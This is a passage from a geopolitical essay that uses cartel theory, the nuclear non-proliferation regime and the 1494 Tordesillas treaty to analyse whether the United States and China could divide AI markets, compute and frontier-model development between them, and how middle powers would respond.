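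Levenstein and Suslow leave out cartels that governments run, such as OPEC, because governments have political as well as commercial aims and can enforce agreements in ways that companies cannot. A partition between two states is closer to OPEC than to the salt producers, so the typical cartel's five or six years is probably a poor guide to how long it would last. The reasons cartels fail are a better guide, because high profits attract outsiders and changing conditions force members to renegotiate in both kinds of cartel.

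### Why a rising outsider cannot promise to stay content

Signatories could avoid having to exclude an outsider by giving it a small share and making it promise never to ask for more. But an outsider that grows stronger will later have reason to break the promise.

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some settlement would therefore leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that no court can hold states to a settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. Call the total value at stake B, the amount the outsider could secure by force M₁, and the amount the leading power could secure by force M₂. With δ as before, no promise that the outsider would keep can satisfy the leading power if

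δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side is how much strength the outsider gains in one period, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. If the left side is larger, the leading power does better to fight while it is still ahead.

Suppose that a war over a trade would destroy a fifth of its value, and that the outsider would win with a probability of 0.1 today and 0.4 in a few years. If the leading power fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the trade's value. If it waits, the outsider will be able to demand 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, leaving it 0.68, so it fights. Both would be better off if the outsider took 0.15 forever, because the outsider can expect only 0.08 from a war today, and the leading power would keep 0.85. But once the outsider could get 0.32, it would no longer settle for 0.15, and both sides know this. If the outsider's chance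 of winning would rise only to 0.3, it could later demand 0.24, and the leading power would wait and keep 0.76. If both states are patient, the leading power in this example fights when the outsider's chance of winning would rise by more than 0.25.

Outsiders kept their promises to Spain and Portugal for about as long as this would suggest. Francis I's ban on voyages to Portugal's discoveries lasted three years. The Dutch kept their 1609 truce for its full twelve years, and in the year it expired they chartered the West India Company to attack Spanish America. In Jamestown's first years, Zúñiga urged Philip III to destroy it, which fitted Powell's reasoning because the colony would never be weaker.

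Some concessions, such as a fort on a trade route or a port where it can repair its ships, themselves make the outsider stronger. Powell reports Fearon's finding that the stronger side can make one concession after another without a war if each shifts the balance of power only slightly. Fighting breaks out when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as a mountain pass might. Signatories can therefore admit an outsider to a trade in stages more safely than they can hand it a fortress.

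Powell also describes a simpler motive for attack. A state may prefer to try once to remove a threat if guarding against it for ever would cost more. Such an attack makes sense against a single small colony such as Fort Caroline, but does little against rivals who can send another fleet the next year.

### A worked example

Suppose an outsider's entry would cost the two signatories 10 a year, 5 each, and keeping it out would cost 8 a year. The table shows what each signatory loses under different arrangements.

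| What happens | Signatory A | Signatory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider enters | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A keeps it out alone | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A and B share the cost of keeping it out | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| They share the cost, but it has risen to 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A pays the outsider to prey only on B | 1 | 5 to 10 | 6 to 11 |

Neither signatory keeps others out alone, because it would spend 8 to save 5. If they share the cost, each spends 4 to save 5, and both gain. If both must pay at the same time, neither has a reason to withdraw, because exclusion would fail without its share and it would lose 5 instead of spending 4. But if A sends its fleet first and B promises to repay half later, B gains by not paying.

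If the cost of exclusion rises to 12, each signatory would spend 6 to save 5, so admitting the outsider is cheaper. This becomes true once the cost passes 10, which could happen because the outsider has built better ships or because there are more coasts to watch. The signatories may not notice at once, and by the time they do, they may get worse terms. In 1559 Spain could have had a French promise to stay out of the places Spain held, but it refused because it wanted more.

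In the last row of the table, the most awkward for the partnership, A pays the outsider 1 to prey only on B, as Portugal in effect did when it opened its harbours to French raiders in 1536. A then loses 1, instead of the 4 it would lose by helping to keep the outsider out. If the outsider turns all its attacks on B, B would lose 10, so it spends 8 to drive the outsider off alone, which also protects A. If the outsider does B only the original harm of 5, B puts up with it. A is better off either way, at least for a while.

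B can respond by refusing to share the cost in later years. If the outsider then enters against both, which costs A 5 a year, the private deal saves A 3 in the first year and loses it an extra 1 in every later year. The deal is a mistake for A if δ is at least 0.75, meaning that A counts a loss next year as at least three quarters as bad as the same loss now. A king who needs money this season may not be that patient. B can also pay the outsider, but the outsider may take money from both signatories and then attack the richer one.

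### Nuclear weapons

The best evidence that two leading powers can keep others out is the small number of countries with nuclear weapons. Before they began cooperating, the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and shared nuclear technology with allied states such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller. Soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear materials for weapons. By 1964 Britain, France and China had all tested bombs.

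The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968. It recognized five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had tested a device before 1967, and every other country that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today. The other four are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any but had probably built its first by 1968. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. More than thirty countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons at some time.

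Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers colluded to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Other scholars had described the Nonproliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, which most countries joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, or as a cartel of the strong. Coe and Vaynman think the treaty depended on both voluntary compliance and coercion. The superpowers had to coerce the few countries that wanted the bomb whatever others did, and this was practical only because most countries complied voluntarily.

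The superpowers had two reasons to act together, according to the political scientist Julia Macdonald's review (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). They could share the burden of enforcement, as in the worked example, and they could avoid exploitation. A superpower that pressured a friendly government alone risked damaging that friendship, and its rival could take advantage. Coe and Vaynman trace the change of policy to the superpowers' trouble with their own newly nuclear allies, France and China. They tested the theory on cases in which countries failed to join or comply with the treaty, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

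The countries that gave up the bomb received something in return. According to the H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), the nuclear states promised to move credibly towards disarmament and offered help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many countries also became safer from their neighbours. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, by Verdier, treats the spread of weapons as many local rivalries, in which each country wants the bomb because its neighbour may get one. If the superpowers can hold both neighbours back with a mix of threats and bribes, neither loses by abstaining. American allies such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection. Spain made no comparable offer to France's subjects, and in 1544 its councils objected even to letting them trade.

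The two leaders did not consistently keep others out. Three other countries already had the bomb when the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accepted all three as nuclear states. Two of them, France and China, did not join until 1992. The United States also relaxed its opposition when it needed a partner. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being", as the historian Hal Brands recalls in the Maddux and Macdonald forum. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

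Historians also disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In the same forum, Leopoldo Nuti argues that the Soviet government worried mostly about West Germany, and that the United States changed course as the Soviet Union caught up with it in nuclear strength and each became able to destroy the other. He does not think trouble with France and China was the main cause. If Nuti is right, the cooperation depended on a rough balance between the two, which other pairs of powers may not have. Petrovics thinks this cooperation is now eroding (*Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026).

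Nuclear weapons were also easier to control than trade. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that satellites and inspectors can often find. Most governments could do without the bomb without losing much, whereas Norman merchants made their living from the voyages that Portugal wanted to stop.

### Persia, 1907 to 1918

On 31 August 1907 Britain and Russia, rivals in Asia for most of the previous century, divided Persia (now Iran) into zones without consulting its government. Russia took the north, including Tehran, and Britain took the south-east, next to British India. They left the land in between open to both. Each promised not to seek railway, bank or telegraph concessions in the other's zone, and not to support anyone from a third country who sought them there. This last promise addressed the danger in the table's last row, which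 the negotiators of 1494 had not provided for.

The partition held up well against outsiders. The Persian parliament protested, and in 1911 it hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to reorganise the country's finances. Russia sent troops and an ultimatum, Britain did not stop Russia, and the Persian government dismissed Shuster. Germany recognised Russia's position in the north that year, and in return Russia stopped opposing a German railway to Baghdad. This agreement alarmed the British, who had not been part of it. In 1915 Britain and Russia secretly agreed that Britain would take most of the middle zone, where a British company had struck oil in 1908.

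The Bolsheviks then took power in Russia in the revolution of November 1917 and renounced the convention early in 1918. The partition had lasted a little over ten years, and no outsider had defeated the signatories. Britain tried to control Persia alone through an agreement of 1919, but the Persian parliament never ratified it.

Cartels have also ended when a member had trouble of its own. When the First World War stopped Germany's bromine producers from exporting, the American company Dow Chemical realised that the German producers could no longer punish it, and it began selling in the regions it had agreed to leave to them. Levenstein and Suslow later found that financial weakness in member firms was an important cause of breakup in a sample of international cartels that American and European authorities had prosecuted.

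An agreement can survive a signatory's collapse, however. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but its nuclear commitments survived because Russia took them over and wanted to keep them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in the following years. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, had rejected the Persian convention because they saw it as the tsar's imperialism.

### Conditions for a durable partition

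The models and cases together suggest that a partition is likely to last if six conditions hold:

1. Keeping outsiders out costs the signatories less than letting them in, and both pay a share. Spain judged that Florida was worth the cost of a fleet and that Virginia was not.
2. Outsiders need something scarce and hard to hide. A bomb requires a large plant, but in the sixteenth century any port with a seaworthy ship and a willing crew could send it to Brazil.
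3. Each signatory can detect the other's private deals with outsiders, and would lose more from the other's response than it could gain from such a deal.
4. Most outsiders prefer the arrangement to having none, so the signatories have to coerce only a few.
5. No outsider gains strength faster than the signatories can agree to give it a larger share.
6. Both signatories remain solvent, and any new government keeps its predecessor's promises.

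The evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. The first is mostly arithmetic, and the third follows from the same model as the test for cheating in cartels. The fourth rests almost entirely on the nuclear case. No single case shows that all six are necessary. For example, condition 5 failed when India and Pakistan built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty survived.

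These cases also can't be used to calculate how often partitions succeed. The nuclear treaty is here because it has worked, and the Persian convention because it ended in an unusual way. Other cases would give a different impression. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided eastern Europe, and the partition ended after 22 months when Germany attacked its partner. In 1904 Britain and France agreed to leave Egypt to Britain and Morocco to France. Germany challenged them over Morocco twice but never got a share of it, and in 1911 accepted part of French equatorial Africa instead. Governments must also have discussed partitions that they never concluded, and these are harder to find. Levenstein and Suslow note the same bias in research on cartels, where successful ones are more likely to leave records.

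The nuclear case is also unfinished. The nuclear treaty opened for signature 58 years ago. At the same point after Tordesillas, in 1552, Spain and Portugal had lost some trade and many ships, but no outsider held a lasting colony in either zone. Spain made its first concession to an outsider, a temporary one, 57 years later.

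## What a division of AI between the United States and China would consist of

As of December 2026 the United States and China have no agreement to divide AI between them. Their companies compete to build the most capable models, and each government leads a coalition of other states. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI, and in September they agreed on a dialogue and a way to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*, a Hindi report, the May meeting produced no AI treaty, no deal to share chips and no wider technology agreement. Since then neither country has made the kind of promise that Castile and Portugal made in 1494, to respect exclusive rights for the other.

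### Two coalitions

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of silicon, other minerals and the semiconductors that AI runs on. The European Commission has since joined on behalf of the European Union. On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed in general terms on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and proposed five working groups on subjects including supply chains and the security of AI systems. They also reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", a phrase that leaves each government with its own export rules.

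China's coalition is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no member of the G7 or the EU. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its stated aims as international cooperation and global governance on AI, in line with the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon were also founders, and that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian site Клерк.ру.

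The American government has reportedly warned signatories of another American document, the AI Opportunity Statement, that they cannot belong to both camps. The warning included the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The fullest account comes from Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, in a machine-written summary of a commentary. In May the Trump administration had assured Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, that joining did not oblige it to choose between the two powers, but by August Singapore had received a letter telling it to do so.

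The quotation is second-hand, but other sources also describe the pressure. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica good and overdue, but doubted that the United States should tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. He said that many governments already worry about depending on the United States, and that Trump's policies may not outlast him.

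The Chinese government has meanwhile been recruiting on the American side. It invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a report by the Brussels news service Rapporteur, relayed in Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that China would also welcome the United States as a member. These invitations would cross a boundary if the coalitions were zones like those of 1494, but neither government has agreed to stay out of the other's coalition.

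### The dialogue and the alert channel

In September, trade talks between the two countries in the United States included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has renamed the technology by executive order. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

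The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. Each side would also use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what either government would do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

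Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a person taking part. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what these were, said they had not gone into definitions. The two presidents also signed a "Peace Declaration" with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, and does not include AI among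 them.

Neither government seems to have announced the separate session that the White House had promised by November, so it is unclear whether officials held it. The known result of the exchange is therefore an oral understanding about military decisions. Bessent described it, and Trump's own remarks add only some of the missing detail. The presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

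These talks take nothing away from third countries. A warning channel helps outsiders if it works, and a promise to keep soldiers in charge of weapons binds only the countries that make it. On 16 November, in the same week as the summit, the US Commerce Department again limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the military understanding would not affect the competition at all.

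### Markets in other countries

The closest equivalent of the 1494 treaty would be an agreement on where each country could sell AI chips and models. The United States would stop selling them in some countries, China would stop in others, and each would refuse to help anyone else sell on the other's side. Britain and Russia made similar promises about railways and banks in Persia in 1907.

Both governments are already trying to push each other's products out of third countries, though without any agreement. In May 2025 the United States extended a ban on the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips to the whole world, and Trump signed large chip deals with Gulf allies. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) saw these events as a turn towards building blocs, in a contest now about standards and adoption as well as models.

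Under such a bargain, an outside country would have to buy from a single supplier, presumably at that supplier's price, and its companies would have to give up models they already use. A government could manage this for chips, which are physical goods, but would have much more trouble with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* notes that in April 2026 the best-ranked open-weight model on one widely used index was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The commentary on Singapore argues that banning Chinese models would hollow out the country's own economy and would fail anyway, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

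The two governments have recently shown some willingness to leave each other alone over territory. According to Bremmer's El Comercio column *Estados Unidos, China y la carrera por la inteligencia artificial*, the Trump administration has put off new arms packages for Taiwan and cut back naval patrols in the South China Sea to keep relations steady. These concessions do not concern AI, and the administration could reverse them, but they are closer to a sphere of influence than anything the two governments have said about technology.

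### The supply of compute

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run models. The United States currently limits how much of it China can get. The best chip that Chinese buyers may import, with a licence, is the H200 from the American company Nvidia. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply.

Under an agreed division, the American government would replace these limits with a fixed allowance for China, and the two governments would jointly decide how much everyone else could have. In return, China could offer access to its minerals. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs with export controls on seven rare earth elements and on rare earth magnets, and Bremmer expects the United States to remain exposed to China's control of processed minerals for some years.

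A country that buys chips would have to accept a quota and probably let inspectors count the chips in its data centres and ask who rents them. A country that makes chips, or the machines that make them, would have to turn customers away under a bargain it had not negotiated. The second demand has no good parallel in 1494. Castile and Portugal wanted the French to stay at home, but they did not need the help of French shipyards to keep others out of the Indies.

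Some outsiders have already objected to rationing in principle. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to computing power and models for every country, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran has its own reasons, being under American sanctions, but the demand would suit any government that expects a small quota.

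### The right to build powerful models

The two powers could also agree that only they may build frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. This would be the closest AI equivalent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each government would license its own developers above some threshold, and other countries would promise to stay below it. France would have to accept that its companies could never catch up, and India would have to accept that it would always rent the best systems from abroad. The non-nuclear states got help with civilian nuclear technology and, in some cases, protection. Countries that gave up frontier AI would similarly get guaranteed access to American and Chinese models, but the two suppliers could later cut them off.

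They would also have to define the threshold. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, so negotiators would probably limit the compute used in training, which a developer has to plan beforehand. As methods improve, the same limit would allow more capable models. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After three years, a developer who obeys the limit could build a model that would have required eight times the limit at signing. To keep capability constant, the signatories would have to halve the limit every year and negotiate each cut, whereas the meridian of 1494, though hard to locate, was fixed.

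A developer can also get round the limit by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. This leaves almost no trace, according to the commentary that Caixin Global summarised.

Neither government has proposed such a division. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An exclusive licence for two countries might not count as globalist, but it would still require him to limit American companies.

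### The writing of rules

The last thing to divide is the authority to decide how developers test AI, what counts as an incident and which uses are prohibited. The two governments could write these rules together and present them to everyone else as finished, or each could write rules for its own coalition and not interfere with the other's.

There are early signs of the second arrangement. One of the five proposed working groups of Pax Silica would deal with policy frameworks, and WAICO is to help its members align their national AI strategies. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how people use AI around the world without having the power to give orders.

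An agreement on joint safety rules would restrict other countries the least. A country can follow a foreign safety standard and still build, buy and sell what it likes. The EU would lose more than most, because it has its own AI law and would have to amend it or make its companies follow two sets of rules. Joint rules would become a partition only if the two powers used them to shut others out, for example by accepting safety certificates only from American and Chinese laboratories.

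Each of these bargains could exist without the others. The United States and China could agree on common rules for testing while competing for customers across Asia. Their current dialogue, if it leads anywhere, seems more likely to produce such rules than a division of markets.

### What the outsiders hold

Most of the states in the table below have joined one of the coalitions, but they would still be outsiders to a bargain between the two leaders.

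| Outsider | What it holds | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips | Pax Silica, through the EU |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes most of the most advanced chips | Not a signatory of the November declaration |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Pax Silica |
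| Japan | Chipmaking machines and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use | Pax Silica |
| United Arab Emirates and Qatar | Money to invest, and oil and gas to power data centres | Pax Silica |
| France | Mistral, which builds its own models and publishes the parameters of some | Pax Silica, through the EU |
| India | Many engineers, a huge market and start-ups that train models for Indian languages | Pax Silica |
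| Indonesia and Brazil | Large markets that both sides want | WAICO |

The first four have the most bargaining power, because China and the United States both depend on what they make. ASML's position may be the strongest. The Caixin Global commentary says that neither side can build advanced chips without European lithography, the process of printing circuits with light. It also says that Europe is letting the United States have this leverage in return for almost nothing, and argues that the leverage will last only if the EU as a whole uses it. The leverage would also disappear if Chinese engineers learned to build comparable machines.

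Countries lower in the table could gain by pooling their resources. Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that mid-sized states were already making agreements on shared digital infrastructure and local AI early that year.

Private companies do not fit in the table because the most important ones are American or Chinese. In *The Two Empires of AI*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat observes that a few American firms have come to control frontier models and that China has the only rival ecosystem. He says this is partly because very few people know how to build the models. Those people can change employers and countries, as Magellan did when he took his knowledge of the Moluccas from Lisbon to Seville.

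The companies also make decisions that look like foreign policy. One leading American developer briefly cut off access to its best systems in 2026, while Moonshot gave its model to anyone with a computer powerful enough to run it. Any partition would have to bind both kinds of company, and the Chinese government would have to stop its start-ups from giving their models away.

### The Tordesillas parallel

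Haluk Tükel (2026) makes the direct comparison with 1494 in *Is the World Heading Toward a New Tordesillas?*, a short article published in March in the Turkish weekly *Gazete Oksijen*. Tükel is a consultant and the founding president of the Institut du Bosphore. He sees two zones of US-Chinese rivalry, one running from the Middle East into central Asia with Iran at its centre, and the other along the Pacific islands from Japan to the Philippines. In his account, semiconductors, energy routes and digital infrastructure now hold the place that cloves and nutmeg held in the sixteenth century. He says other commentators draw the same parallel but does not name them.

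Tükel acknowledges that the comparison has limits. He thinks the sixteenth-century world was simple enough for two empires to divide, whereas the EU, India, Russia and other regional powers now matter too much for any single line. But other powers also mattered in the sixteenth century, so this is a similarity between the two cases. French merchants were in Brazil within about twenty years of the treaty, and the Ottomans and the rulers of Aceh and Ternate did not act as if Spain and Portugal had divided the world.

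He describes two powers competing for the same places, whereas the treaty of 1494 was an agreement not to compete for them. The present rivalry looks more like the quarrel over the Moluccas between 1521 and 1529, before Charles V sold his claim.

Other writers speak of empire. In October, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that controlling chips, models, energy and finance lets Washington and Beijing set conditions for innovation everywhere, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). The two countries could both have such empires without an agreement between them.

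| | 1494 | AI in December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two divide | Lands and sea routes, most of them still unknown | Nothing yet, but possibly markets, compute, the right to build or the writing of rules | Partial, since nobody knows what future models will be worth either |
| Who blesses it | The pope, whose authority every king in western Europe recognised | Nobody that both governments and the outsiders accept | No |
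| How they measure the line | In leagues, with no reliable way to find longitude at sea | By counting chips, which is possible, or by testing capability, which has to wait until the model exists | Good for capability, poor for chips |
| Who the private entrants are | Shipowners and merchants, mostly subjects of excluded rulers | Companies and their staff, the strongest of them inside the two powers | Poor |

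The lack of an outside authority's approval matters most for an agreement over compute or the right to build AI, because other countries would have to enforce it. The UN Security Council is the only body that could give such an agreement legal force everywhere. France, Britain and Russia, which the agreement would exclude, could each veto it there.

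## Three forecasts of what outsiders would do

Most writers on AI and world politics describe two dominant powers that compete, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a partition. Much of the writing is advice to "middle powers", states such as Britain, Japan, France and India that have money and capable governments but cannot match either leader alone. Some of these writers give outsiders good reasons to think they could weaken a division. Others think nobody else could keep up with the United States and China. A third group, mostly concerned with American strategy, gives reasons to doubt that the two would agree to share.

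### Outsiders would erode it

Building a model is easier for a follower than for the first developer, because the follower knows that it can be done and does not have to run the experiments that failed. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) calls this "fast following" and says that it lets middle powers trail the leaders by about a year, but leaves open whether it will keep working.

The best evidence for copying comes from *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which wants to stop it. *2028* explains how Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones without legal access to the best chips. They open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil the American models. They also rent restricted chips in South-East Asia, where, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship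 models. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

China has far more engineers and money than countries like Brazil or Indonesia, so its success doesn't show that they could do the same. But they may not need to. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that anyone can get Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier for very little money, which weakens the case for spending heavily to build another. That argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models openly, and Anthropic reports that they have begun to keep the best ones private.

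Outsiders also control things the leaders need. Winter-Levy and Leicht explain that this leverage lasts longer when the need is continuous. Chip factories always need ASML's machines and expertise, whereas a country that sells its store of training data has nothing left to bargain with. They think India could lose its leverage this way if it sells its professional-services data piecemeal. Outsiders can also provide sites for data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, so a country that can get one built quickly has something to bargain with.

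An outsider might even prosper without controlling any models. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI produces little of value until someone combines it with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several developers sell similar models, competition will also push down the price, and most of the gains will go to users. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to work. A partition would weaken this argument, because the signatories would no longer compete for the same customers.

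The post also advises middle powers to be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses them AI good enough for their security. They would have that option because each leader gains customers when the other shuts them out. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, summarising the October essay by Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, reports that Beijing's cheaper and more open technology can attract countries that cannot afford or obtain American systems. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, doubts that developing countries would listen to American warnings if Chinese companies sold them cheaper models. A signed agreement would forbid such sales but would not remove the incentive to make them. Portugal helped French raiders in 1536 despite its treaty with Spain.

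The most ambitious plan is for outsiders to build a frontier developer of their own. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. In response, *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) estimated that a coalition of democracies would have to spend roughly $500 billion over four years to avoid depending on such decisions. More than half would pay for about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would need five or six gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy out about half of the middle powers' existing AI companies, such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Taxpayers would carry most of the risk, and their governments would own the developer,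 as with Airbus.

Leicht expected some readers to take this as a plan and others as proof that it would never work. He named the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely founders. He doubted that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. The United States could tempt members away one at a time with data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls, so he wanted each government to commit most of its contribution irrevocably. In an interview later that month with Tom Reed (2026), he said the project probably would not happen and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praised the essay but warned that it could become a case for doing nothing.

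Other advisers recommend cheaper measures. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a leader, share sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several countries as insurance. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool large training runs, buy from one another, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where governments care more about who controls the technology than about what it costs.

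Almost all these plans assume that the United States and China are competing, which is a serious weakness if that competition ends. Malaysia can court both countries because both want its business. Winter-Levy and Leicht themselves warn that countries relying on this approach could lose access if the world divides into blocs, and an agreed division of markets would create those blocs deliberately. A country could not credibly threaten to turn to China if China had promised not to sell to it.

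The plans also need American help. Leicht told Reed that a coalition would have to start with American chips and probably with American coding agents, the AI systems that now write much of the software in leading laboratories. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The State Department's draft letter against joining rival AI initiatives does not mention China, and Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project too.

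The strongest arguments for erosion are that a partition would not end outsiders' control of inputs or remove the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

The Iberian evidence for this forecast is the early French trade in Brazil and Portugal's readiness to help Spain's enemies. The French merchants' independence is a problem for the forecast, however. A shipowner in Dieppe could fit out a ship and hire a crew without Portugal's permission, whereas a European laboratory would have to buy its chips from an American company, with permission from the US government, whose control it was trying to escape.

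### Nobody else could keep up

Tugendhat and his co-author, Christopher Ahlberg, count a state as sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, run and protect advanced systems for defence and other sensitive work without depending on anyone else or needing their permission. This takes a small pool of elite specialists, a great deal of reliable electricity, and investors who can wait a long time for a return. They find that only the United States and China have all three on the scale required.

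Everyone else is short of specialists, energy or capital. The Gulf states have capital and energy but few specialists. Britain has specialists but lacks energy and capital, and Google bought its leading laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014. DeepMind still has its offices in London, but Tugendhat and Ahlberg note that American export controls would apply to it in a crisis. Russia has energy, but its specialists and capital are leaving. Tugendhat and Ahlberg expect some countries to align with a leader and others to seek influence through partnerships.

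Applied strictly, their test would also exclude the United States, because American companies train their models on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. The forecast therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that outsiders depend on the leaders more than the leaders depend on them. That is probably true of most outsiders now, but less clearly true of the Netherlands or Taiwan.

The leaders' advantage may also grow by itself. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe a cycle in which computing power produces better models, which attract users, whose payments buy more computing power. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the middle powers will never catch up if building models still takes enormous amounts of energy, chips and money, and if developers can use advanced models to make better ones quickly.

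Faster progress hurts followers even if they copy as quickly as before. If the leaders' models double in some measure of capability every T months and an outsider stays L months behind, the outsider's best model has 2^(−L/T) of the leaders' capability, a fraction that shrinks as T gets shorter.

| Leaders' capability doubles every | Outsider one year behind | Outsider two years behind |
|---|---|---|
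| 8 months | 35% | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 months | 1.6% | 0.02% |

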